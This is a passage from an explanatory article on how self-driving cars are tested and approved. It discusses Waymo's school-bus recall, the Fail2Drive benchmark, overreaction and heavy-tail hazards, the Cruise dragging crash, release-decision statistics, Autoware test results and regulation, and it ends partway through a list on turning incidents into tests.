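A repair can be too narrow even if nobody was trying to raise a test score. Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses, and what happened next is unusually well documented. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and wait until the bus retracts the sign.

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

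School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record drivers who pass them illegally. Late in 2025, the city's school district sent Waymo a letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*) that counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November.

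The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The cars didn't have to go back to a workshop, because they all had the new software by then. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

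The district also helped Waymo collect data. In a statement included in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo says the work covered "various light patterns and conditions" and reports a material improvement since its software update. Testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature describes a parking-lot session for which Waymo brought two cars and its host provided seven school buses from different manufacturers.

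The violations continued. Some of the five after 5 November may have come before the update, so those five don't show that it failed. But the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* reports another on 25 March.

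In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

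### What the repair shows

Nobody has established why the update did not end the violations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report whose headline said the district's help had not worked. He speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, the approach used in research systems such as InterFuser. An end-to-end system can learn sophisticated behaviour with less initial engineering, but if it learns a bad habit, engineers may struggle to find the examples that will train it away.

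Koopman calls this speculation, and the known facts also fit more ordinary explanations. According to the NTSB, which is still investigating, the car in the 12 January incident stopped and consulted a remote assistant, who wrongly answered "No". That violation can be explained without a theory about how neural networks learn. Another possible explanation is that seven buses in a parking lot were too different from a bus in rush-hour traffic at dusk.

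Whatever the cause, a test set could easily miss this defect. If a test ends when the car stops, a car that sets off again too early will pass. The test has to continue until the bus withdraws its sign.

The failure was probably also rare per encounter. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Suppose a car drives on illegally in one encounter out of 1,000. Even before the repair, there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no violation in 50 staged encounters. By the rule of three, the team would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a violation to show that the rate was below one in 1,000.

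Engineers can check whether a repair is narrow by keeping some of the variations out of training. With seven buses, they could train the software on five and test it on the other two, and do the same with light patterns and times of day. If the car always waits for the five buses but sometimes passes the other two, the software has learned to recognise particular buses rather than to follow the rule.

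### Obstacles the software has never met

The same weakness can affect every kind of object in a test set. Researchers often test driving systems on the same scenarios they trained them on, with the same few models of cars, cones and pedestrians. Even if the exact routes differ, a system can do well by recognising familiar patterns. Landymore's *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos* quotes Andreas Geiger, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, as saying that apparently strong results "may just be strong memorization".

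In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much this matters, using 100 pairs of short routes they built in the Carla simulator. One route in each pair has a familiar hazard, and the other has the same road and traffic with a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. One of the team's videos shows a simulated car hitting an elephant.

On average, seven learned driving systems successfully completed 63 per cent of the familiar routes and 48 per cent of the changed ones. The relative drop averaged 22.8 per cent across the seven systems. A program with hand-written rules and exact information about the scene succeeded on 97 per cent of the familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of the changed ones, which shows that the changed routes can be driven. It does not show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises, because the researchers had extended the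 program to cover the new scenarios.

For the four best systems, the size of the drop depended on what had changed. The figures are for a score that combines successful routes with a general driving score:

| Change | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs an unfamiliar response | Lorries block the whole road, so it has to stop and wait | 53.6% |
| The car has to steer around something unfamiliar | A parked car stands at an odd angle | 33.6% |
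| The car has to slow down for something unfamiliar | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Something harmless appears | A cone stands in the next lane | Small |

The elephant is a poor guide to where the systems are weak. The systems often braked for animals, especially those with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, but they missed more of the low ones, such as pigs and crocodiles. They did much worse at steering around ordinary objects that were not in their training data. All four systems also drove into a wall with a photograph of a road on it.

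Small changes to the test scenes showed which cues the driving systems relied on. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it can't miss any of them. It handled roadworks perfectly with both the cones and the large warning sign in place, but failed every time when the researchers removed only the cones. TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, relied on the sign and failed when the researchers removed it.

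A similar shortcut appears in a test where another vehicle runs a red light. In the familiar version, an emergency vehicle takes the automated car's right of way. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary car, PlanT 2.0 and another system, SimLingo, crashed more often. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that both systems had learned to expect only emergency vehicles to break the rules. A team that tested only with emergency vehicles would have overestimated how well these systems cope with an ordinary driver who runs a red light.

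Familiar cases can also mislead a team that is choosing between systems. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven on familiar routes, at 85 per cent, but fell to 58 per cent on the changed ones. TransFuser++ fell less, from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent, and had the highest rate on the changed routes. With 100 routes of each kind, chance could explain a lead of 3 points, but not a drop of 27 points.

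The drop measures how much a system's performance depends on familiar scenes. It doesn't measure an increase in risk, because nobody knows how often a car meets such changes. The tests used research systems in a simulator that looks only roughly like the real world, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to cars on the road. A commercial developer could use the same method to measure this dependence in its own software.

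The new cases won't stay unfamiliar, because the researchers have published all of the benchmark's routes, scenarios and objects. The rules forbid developers to train on them, but compliance depends on the developers' honesty. A regulator could use the published tools to make similar cases and keep those secret. It could also run the program with hand-written rules on each new case to check that a safe response exists.

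### Cars that brake for everything

A car can avoid most staged collisions by braking hard whenever anything comes near it. If the test set contains only real dangers, this looks like skill, and the score will be too high. The error grows as engineers remove more uneventful cases.

*SafeBench*, an early benchmark presented by Xu, Ding and colleagues in 2022, reported a trade-off between performance in dangerous situations and performance in ordinary driving. The researchers tested four simple driving systems on ordinary driving and on 2,352 generated scenarios of eight types, including one with a red-light runner. They measured needless caution only indirectly, by metrics such as average acceleration and route completion time. The systems were small research programs that learned by trial and error, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

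Engineers can detect overreaction directly by giving each hazard a harmless twin, a test that looks the same until the moment when the danger would begin. In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. In its twin, she stops at the edge of the van and waits. A driver runs the red light in one test and brakes late but stops at the line in the other. Suppose two releases of the same software get these results, with 100 tests of each kind:

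| | Pedestrian steps out: crashes | Pedestrian waits: needless hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 8 | 1 |
| New release | 2 | 40 |

On the dangerous tests alone, the new release is four times as good. Whether it is safer on the road depends on how often cars meet each situation. Suppose that 5,000 pedestrians wait for every one who steps out, and that one needless hard stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end crash. For each pedestrian who steps out, the old release brakes needlessly 50 times and the new one 2,000 times. The expected number of pedestrian and rear-end crashes combined is then 0.085 for the old release and 0.22 for the new one.

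Hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than being hit from behind. In this example, the new release does less harm overall if one pedestrian crash counts as much as four rear-end crashes, but more harm if it counts as much as three. A hard test set can't show which release does less harm, because it doesn't include how often each situation occurs on the road or how much each kind of crash should count. It may also leave out the crashes that overreaction causes. For instance, Waymo's comparison with its reference driver excludes collisions in which something hits only the rear of the car.

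Fail2Drive, a newer study, tested systems with harmless changes, such as roadworks in the next lane or a crowd standing safely on the pavement. Most systems kept high scores, so overreaction was a smaller problem than failing to react. But PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10 per cent more slowly on average, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around roadworks that were not in its way, which risked a collision with other traffic. Overall scores stayed high despite these reactions, so teams should record braking, speed and steering in the harmless tests as well as crashes.

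They also have to decide how much caution is reasonable. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, based on Waymo's model.

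That comparison covers only the response after the child appeared. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools when children are arriving or leaving. A harmless version of this event, in which no child appears, should therefore not penalise a car for approaching slowly, but only for braking or swerving that an attentive driver in the same place would not have needed.

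### Are most crashes ordinary?

A hard test set can also miss failures in ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues claim that over 90 per cent of automated cars' crashes happen in ordinary conditions, citing *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. In that study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones.

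The article's text doesn't give that figure. It reports that about 5 per cent of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and that inattention or poor driving accounted for 1.8 per cent. If these groups don't overlap, about 93 per cent of the crashes remain, which may be where the claim comes from. But the remainder includes crashes in the rain, which made up 11 per cent of the total, and crashes at dawn or dusk.

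The data are also a poor match for driverless cars. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise. Some of the other cars were under manual control at the time. When a car with an automated driving system ran into the back of a human-driven car, a person was driving the automated car in 72 per cent of cases.

Even if the claim is right, a share of crashes is not a risk per encounter. To compare the risks, we need to know how much driving takes place in each kind of condition:

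relative risk = (share of crashes in unusual conditions / share of driving in them) ÷ (share of crashes in ordinary conditions / share of driving in them)

If 5 per cent of crashes happen in unusual conditions, the result depends entirely on the exposure:

| Share of driving in unusual conditions | Risk per mile compared with ordinary driving |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 10 times as high |
| 5% | The same |
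| 20% | About a fifth |

The comparison with human drivers slightly supports the opposite conclusion. Only 1.3 per cent of their crashes happened at roadworks or the scenes of earlier incidents, about a quarter of the share for automated vehicles. This may mean that such places are especially difficult for automated systems, or only that test cars drive through more of them.

Abdel-Aty and Ding's best-known result, that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk are 5.25 times as high for automated cars, needs the same caution. As they explain, they compared crashes with other crashes, not with uneventful drives. The result therefore means that dawn and dusk were over-represented among the automated cars' crashes in the matched data, not that an automated car is 5.25 times as likely as a human driver to crash on a given drive at dusk.

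Liu and colleagues are still right to include easy cases. Better evidence for this is that InterFuser and MILE ran red lights even though they had handled the harder yellow lights well.

### More dangers than anyone can list

Koopman's main argument against relying on a list of hard cases is that the list would never end. He expects dangerous situations to have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of kinds are each so rare that training data probably don't include them, but together are common enough to matter. He compares them to lottery jackpots. Records of a million tickets will probably not include the biggest prize, though people care about it most.

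Many of these situations combine ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then continue when the way is clear, even if somebody is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Even after thousands of encounters with people, poles and stop signs, the software may confuse the two situations.

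An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the tail matters. Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once in 100,000 miles, and it drives 270 million miles, about as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by the middle of 2026. It will meet about 2,700 surprises:

| | Short list | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
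| Kinds met in 270 million miles | All 100, about 27 times each | About 2,700, nearly all of them once |
| Surprises prevented by repairing every kind met | Practically all | About 0.3% |

At the start, the fleet's crash rate would be the same in both cases, so engineers can't use it to tell which is closer to reality. They can use the surprises instead, by sorting them into kinds. The share of surprises that are the only one of their kind is roughly the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 100 out of 400 surprises are the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a one in four chance of being a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the kinds, so they should fix the categories before they count.

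Koopman gives the main reply to his own argument, which is that developers only need to catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and points to the number of incidents in the news. But news reports don't show how many miles the cars drove without an incident. Waymo's crash rates are much better evidence about the remaining risk, and they are far below those of human drivers. However, they reflect the work of remote assistants as well as the software, and they cover too few miles for us to learn much about deaths.

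The heavy tail is also less of a problem if the car has general skills. A car that brakes for anything large and solid in its lane doesn't need separate training for elephants, slides and hay bales. The systems tested on unfamiliar obstacles lacked that skill, which makes their results more worrying than the low scores alone would suggest. A team can test for it by leaving whole kinds of object out of the training data and putting them in the hidden tests. The results would then give some evidence of how the car would handle objects that nobody has thought of, provided those objects resemble the hidden ones in the ways that affect the software.

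Two other recalls in 2026 involved floods and roadworks, which any list of hazards would include. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but fail to stop. In the other recall, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Because these are failures in known situations, they support Koopman less than they first seem to.

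While Waymo worked on the software, it narrowed the operating domain by tightening its weather limits in response to the floods and restricting freeway driving in response to the construction zones. Either restriction reduces the danger without improving how the car drives, so the failed cases should stay in the test set until the new software passes them.

### One danger after another

A car can also pass a separate test of each hazard and fail when one follows another. Cruise, then one of Waymo's main competitors, had such a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* describes the sequence:

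1. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled.
2. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her, and then stopped.
3. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath.
4. The software followed its rule of pulling over after a collision. The car accelerated to 7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

Tests of the separate steps might not have revealed the danger. A test with a pedestrian in the road usually ends at the impact, and engineers score the speed of the collision. If an attentive driver would also have hit the pedestrian, the car might pass. Another test might check whether the car pulls over after a minor crash. The car would pass that test too, because moving out of traffic is normally right. Pulling over became dangerous only because a person was under the car and the software had lost track of her.

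The reference drivers described earlier would not have helped with the last step, because they model how people avoid a collision, not what they do after one. An attentive driver who had just run over somebody would probably find out where the person was before driving on.

FreightWaves also reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the car had several earlier opportunities to avoid hitting her. Its software did not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be struck. A test that began when she landed in front of the car would have left out those opportunities, and one that ended at the impact would have left out the dragging.

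Engineers can't write a test for every sequence of hazards. With 100 hazards, there are 9,900 ways for one to follow another, even before speeds and distances vary. But engineers can let each test run until the car has stopped safely and has good reason to move again, and use the final state of one test as the start of the next. They can also remove information at the worst moment, such as by hiding a person from the sensors just after an impact, and check that the car stays where it is.

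The cars in San Francisco and Austin both stopped, then started moving again while someone was still in danger. A hard test set that measures only how well a car stops would miss both failures.

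## Using both kinds of evidence to decide on release

Before a company releases a new version of its software, it has scores from staged tests for each safety group and an estimate of how often the car will crash on the road. It has to use both to decide whether to release the new version, and one may support release when the other doesn't.

One way to combine the evidence is to calculate a single total. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) suggests calculating the expected loss, which weights failures by frequency and severity, over the whole operating domain. If the total is lower than that of a good human-driven car, the system has what safety engineers call a positive risk balance. But in a total, good results in common situations can offset bad results in rare ones. The alternative is to let bad results on either the hard test sets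 or the representative data block a release.

### A good average and a failed group

Suppose a release has an estimated crash rate far below that of human drivers but does badly with cyclists who swerve around an open car door. In 400 staged scenarios, the car hits the cyclist in 60 and the reference driver in 36. If the car meets such a swerve once in 5 million miles, the difference adds only 0.012 crashes per million miles, far too few to detect in an estimate of the overall rate. But a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would hit two or three more cyclists each year than attentive drivers would in the same encounters.

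Blocking the release also keeps the previous version on the road. If that version is as good as the reference driver around cyclists but has 20 more injury crashes of other kinds a year than the new one, a two-month delay causes about three extra injury crashes and prevents less than half a cyclist crash. On these figures, the company should release the new version.

But the figures may be wrong. Swerves could be ten times as common as the team thinks, and the failure could be part of a wider fault, such as ignoring what people in parked cars are about to do. Cyclists would also bear the extra risk while other people got most of the benefit. A failed group of tests should therefore stop a release at least until engineers know why the car failed. The company may then find a third option, such as keeping the new version off streets where cyclists ride beside parked cars.

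### A clean set of tests and a poor crash rate

Suppose that a release passes in every safety group but has 20 injury crashes in 4 million simulated miles of ordinary driving, or 5 per million miles, compared with 4 for human drivers. Passing the tests does not make up for the higher crash rate, because the test set may leave out the kinds of crashes that occurred. Waymo's collision tests, as Kusano and colleagues describe them, cover only conflicts that other road users start, so a car that turns too late across oncoming traffic could pass them all.

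With only twenty crashes, however, the 95 per cent range runs from about 3.1 to 7.7 crashes per million miles, so the car could be safer than human drivers or nearly twice as dangerous. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must show.

In an example from Myers and Saigol, the acceptable rate is one severe outcome in 10 million tests, and the car completes 10 million tests. If there are no severe outcomes, the company still hasn't shown that the car is safe, because a car exactly at the limit would also have none 37 per cent of the time. If there are two, the regulator hasn't shown that the car is dangerous, because an acceptable car could have had two by chance. Myers and Saigol conclude that any result from zero to two is inconclusive. Three is also inconclusive, because a car at the limit would have three or more severe outcomes about 8 per cent of the time,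 which is above their 5 per cent threshold. They appear to have used the probability of exactly two outcomes, 18 per cent, where the usual test uses the probability of two or more.

All these cars go on the road if the regulator has to prove danger, and none do if the company has to prove safety, which would take about 30 million tests without a failure. Requiring the company to prove safety is better for a driverless car, because the company controls the evidence and the public takes the risk. However, that standard is very hard to meet for the rarest outcomes. Myers and Saigol suggest judging those by less serious events, such as lost safety margins, but this assumes that minor and serious harm rise and fall together.

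A company can at least stop minor injuries from hiding deaths. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares the rates separately at each of three levels of injury:

*k* × system's injury rate < human injury rate, at every level

With *k* = 2, for example, the system's rate would have to be less than half the human rate at each level. The framework leaves out collisions that other people cause and the system can't prevent. The human rate has to leave out the same kind of collision, or the comparison will be biased in the system's favor.

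### Better on average, worse for pedestrians

The hardest conflict comes up when a company already has a good system and wants to replace it with a better one. Take these invented results for two releases:

| Conflict | Encounters per million miles | Old release crashes | New release crashes | Old crashes per million miles | New crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 20 | 2% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
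| A driver runs a red light | 2 | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 1 | 4% | 8% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The new release has 30 per cent fewer crashes but hits twice as many pedestrians. If the reference driver hits the pedestrian in 10 per cent of cases, both releases pass in that group, so neither a comparison with the reference driver nor a comparison of totals will reveal the regression. The new release prevents five vehicle crashes for each extra pedestrian crash, so it does more harm overall if one pedestrian crash counts for more than five vehicle crashes.

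Before arguing about that number, the team should check that the regression is real. Both releases drove the same 400 pedestrian scenarios, and the old one crashed in 16 and the new one in 32. Suppose the new release avoided 10 of the old crashes and had 26 new ones. Only these 36 scenarios provide evidence of a difference between the releases. If the releases were equally good, about 18 of the 36 would be new crashes, and 26 or more would occur by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time.

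That result is less convincing than it looks because the team has 35 groups to look at. If each had 36 changed cases, the chance of at least one split this bad by luck would be about 18 per cent. The team should therefore run both releases on fresh pedestrian cases. If the regression persists, the team can keep the old release on the road while engineers study the failures. At Waymo's present mileage of about 17 million miles a month, waiting a month would mean about 3.4 more crashes with vehicles that cut in and 0.7 fewer with pedestrians. A short wait seems reasonable given the risk of a lasting increase in pedestrian crashes, but a wait of a year would not.

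### How Waymo decides

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives an early account of a release decision that used both kinds of evidence. At the time, Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles in automated mode, but only 74,000 with no human driver. Engineers used staged tests to check that the car could handle a chosen list of situations. They then used what Waymo calls simulated deployments to assess how the same software would perform on the road without a driver.

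Waymo could test new software in two ways. It could run the software on recordings of past drives, which is fast and covers many miles. Or it could let the software drive on public roads with a test driver, and simulate only what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The second method is slower but more believable, because the software controlled the car for most of the drive. Both methods need a model of how other people would have reacted to the car, and Waymo acknowledged that such models were uncertain.

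The simulated deployments were also meant to check whether the engineers had chosen the right scenarios for the staged tests. If a car passes the staged tests but crashes in simulated deployments, the test set is either missing scenarios or too easy.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo now uses. Waymo was still pointing the public to its published acceptance criteria in September 2026. Six of the twelve deal directly with how the car drives:

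| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and likely injuries compared with the reference driver, by scenario group | Staged |
| Predicted collision risk | Estimated crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases | Statistical |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Statistical |
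| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter | Both |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, from all the other criteria | Both |
| High severity | Coverage of situations likely to cause bad injuries, how often new ones turn up, and how the car handles them | Both |

The other criteria concern system safety, cybersecurity, checks on requirements, software bugs, known risks and monitoring after release. The high-severity criterion fills a gap in the collision tests because it covers conflicts that the car starts as well as those it must respond to.

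Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo needs both overall statistics and tests of single events. Neither kind of evidence can formally block a release on its own. No criterion ranks above the others, and a single failing indicator seldom shows by itself that the risk is unreasonable. Still, they note that single events have in the past blocked a whole deployment or restricted one already on the road.

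There is a good argument for leaving room for judgement, because with dozens of scores, some will fall short by chance, and a rigid rule would block good releases. The risk is that people who want to launch will find reasons to excuse a bad score. Waymo guards against this by fixing its targets before each evaluation. The specialist in charge of each method then reports the results, a committee of senior staff recommends a decision, and a safety board of executives makes it.

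All of these people work for Waymo. The paper gives no targets, though it says that the minimum score in the collision tests varies between groups. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the car is allowed to do worse than the reference driver in some groups, or which result took priority when two conflicted. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a car is ready.

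The safety board can also approve a release with limits. It can leave dense fog out of the operating domain, release the software to part of the fleet first, send fewer cars to a less familiar city, or cap the total mileage. Suppose the evidence shows only that the car will have fewer than 0.15 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the board allows 2 million miles in the first month, it should expect fewer than 0.3 such crashes. A mileage cap limits the total harm while the company learns more, but it doesn't make the car safer for the pedestrians it encounters.

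### Tying each result to a claim

A safety case explains why meeting a list of criteria makes the car safe enough. The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research produced for automated vehicles. According to Waymo, it requires specific goals and evidence-based arguments that the system meets them, but doesn't prescribe a design process or testing method. A developer can use Waymo's reference driver or something quite different, as long as it can defend the choice.

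In practice, engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim even though the evidence seems to support it. Part of a safety case about red-light runners might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids red-light runners at least as well as an attentive driver | Staged tests | The tests give more warning than real drivers do |
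| It meets one in 100,000 junction crossings | Counts at ordinary junctions | The new city has longer red lights and more impatient drivers |
| Such crashes are therefore rare enough | The two results multiplied together | The staged cases don't resemble the counted ones |
| The team has not missed a common kind of conflict at junctions | Few new kinds in recent road tests | The road tests took place only in daylight |

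The staged result supports only the first claim. Showing that crashes will be rare also requires the second, and the table makes it easy to see when someone has skipped it. The table also helps when results conflict. If the car passes the red-light tests but has more red-light crashes than the team predicted, at least one claim in the table is false, and the team can check the defeaters to look for the error.

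*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's approach. Each of the later twelve criteria forms a branch of the company's safety case, with one set of claims that the criterion is reasonable and another that the method can show whether the car meets it. People who did not develop the methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This is better than letting the test team assess its own work, but a company can still leave out an awkward claim, so a regulator should look for missing claims before checking the ones included.

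### One driving system, two tests

Most companies publish so little that readers can rarely see both kinds of test on the same car. In the second part of their 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues report both for Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. They tested it on the virtual streets of Mcity in daylight and good weather. The US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation paid for part of the research, according to the preprint.

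For the Behavioral Competency Test, they chose 14 driving skills. These cover the types of crash that made up 63.3 per cent of all crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021, so more than a third of crashes were of other types. Each skill had between 33 and 99 cases, 783 altogether, and the system drove each case three times. A single collision was enough to fail a skill. Autoware passed 6 and failed 8:

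| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a left-turning vehicle | 56% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 46% | Fail |
| Turn right | 32% | Fail |
| Join a roundabout | 7% | Fail |
| Respond to a right-turning vehicle | 3% | Fail |
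| Turn left across traffic | 3% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a traffic light | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle that cuts in, follow a vehicle, respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane, and pass a stopped vehicle | 0% | Pass |

Autoware hit no pedestrians in 150 runs at crosswalks, but hit one in 78 of 99 runs elsewhere. This resembles the failure of Uber's car in Tempe, whose software predicted that people would cross only near crosswalks, although the cause may be different here. Autoware also passed some tests by being very cautious, overreacting to 81 per cent of the vehicles that cut in.

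A rule that fails a skill after one collision treats a 3 per cent failure rate the same as a 79 per cent one. The test also becomes harder to pass as runs are added. A car that crashes in one run out of 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting through all 2,349 runs without a collision. A regulator who adopted this rule would have to fix the number of runs, or allow a small failure rate and test whether the car exceeds it.

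In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about one every 330 miles. Official records show one every 330,000 miles for human drivers, a rate about 1,000 times lower. The true difference may be smaller, because the records miss many minor crashes and the simulator counts collisions at less than 5 miles per hour. But even if people crashed ten times as often as the records show, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 100 times higher.

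The system therefore fails both tests. This is weak evidence that the two tests usually give the same result, because a car that crashes every 330 miles would fail almost any test. To find out, researchers would have to run both tests on a range of systems, including some close to the pass mark, and compare the rankings.

Autoware handled every traffic-light case in the staged competency test correctly. In continuous traffic, however, it stopped on a green light in the middle of a junction because its prediction software, which took no account of traffic lights, predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red. The staged test had shown that Autoware obeys its own light, but not that it can predict how other cars respond to theirs.

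The continuous test also showed that Autoware could get stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. This was a new fault, and the developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it. A third problem was that Autoware didn't slow down for aggressive drivers joining a roundabout until they were already in its path.

Liu and colleagues present all three as examples of what the statistical test can uncover. Only the stuck car is a strong example, because the Autoware manual already listed the traffic-light limitation and the competency test had already shown the roundabout problem, with collisions in 46 per cent of runs. The stuck car and the stop on green weren't crashes, so a team that looked only at the estimated crash rate, without watching what the car did, would have missed them.

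In continuous traffic, Autoware was also involved in rear-end and sideswipe crashes, although it had passed the tests for following, cut-ins and vehicles drifting in from the next lane. Other vehicles may have caused some of these crashes by running into Autoware, so the two sets of results don't clearly conflict. The comparison also leaves out perception, because the researchers had bypassed it.

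Two demonstrations on the real Mcity track were much smaller. In one, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 relied on its own sensors and passed five cases with a left-turning dummy car and five with a child dummy away from a crosswalk. These ten passes show that an outside body can run such tests on a commercial car, but they are weak evidence about the car itself, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. In the other, Autoware controlled a real Lincoln among simulated vehicles. When one of them ran a red light, the Lincoln slowed but still collided with it.

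### What regulators require

European rules already compare automated cars with a good human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems that can hand control back to a driver, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles. Both regulations treat risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

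That baseline is hard to apply using crash statistics alone, because nobody knows how many miles people drive competently and carefully. Engineers can run a model of a careful driver through staged scenarios, but those results don't measure overall risk. A manufacturer that takes the baseline's wording seriously therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

Nolte and colleagues point out that neither regulation defines risk or safety. This could matter in a case like the one with the cyclists. A manufacturer might argue that the car passes because the overall risk is lower. An approval authority might reply that the car must be free of unreasonable risk to other road users, who include cyclists. The definition of unreasonable risk doesn't clearly settle which of them is right.

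These two regulations compare with the UN's June 2026 regulation for driverless systems and with American plans as follows:

| Rules | Staged scenarios | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, with set speeds and braking rates for some situations | Implied by the comparison of overall risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Implied by the same comparison |
| UN regulation of June 2026 | Yes, in simulation and on tracks | Yes, but how much depends on the safety case |
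| Planned US performance standards | Probably | Unclear |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was accelerating work on performance standards for automated cars. If these are fixed tests with a pass mark, like many standards for ordinary cars, they will require only staged scenarios. A company could then prepare for the published tests, and passing them would be weak evidence about its cars' crash rate. The agency could add statistical evidence on crash rates fairly cheaply because it already collects crash reports, but it would also have to collect data on miles driven.

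### Turning incidents into tests

A release decision rests on predictions, which the company can check during the first weeks on the road. Suppose it expected two injury crashes in the first month and there were six. If the prediction was right, six or more would happen only about one time in 60, so the company should pause the rollout. Waymo has on-call engineers who can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour.

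The flooding recall of 2026 shows how an incident can improve the test set. A team could turn the cars' failure to stop for a flooded lane into tests in several steps:

1. Recreate the incident and run the old software on it. If the old software passes, the test doesn't contain whatever caused the failure.
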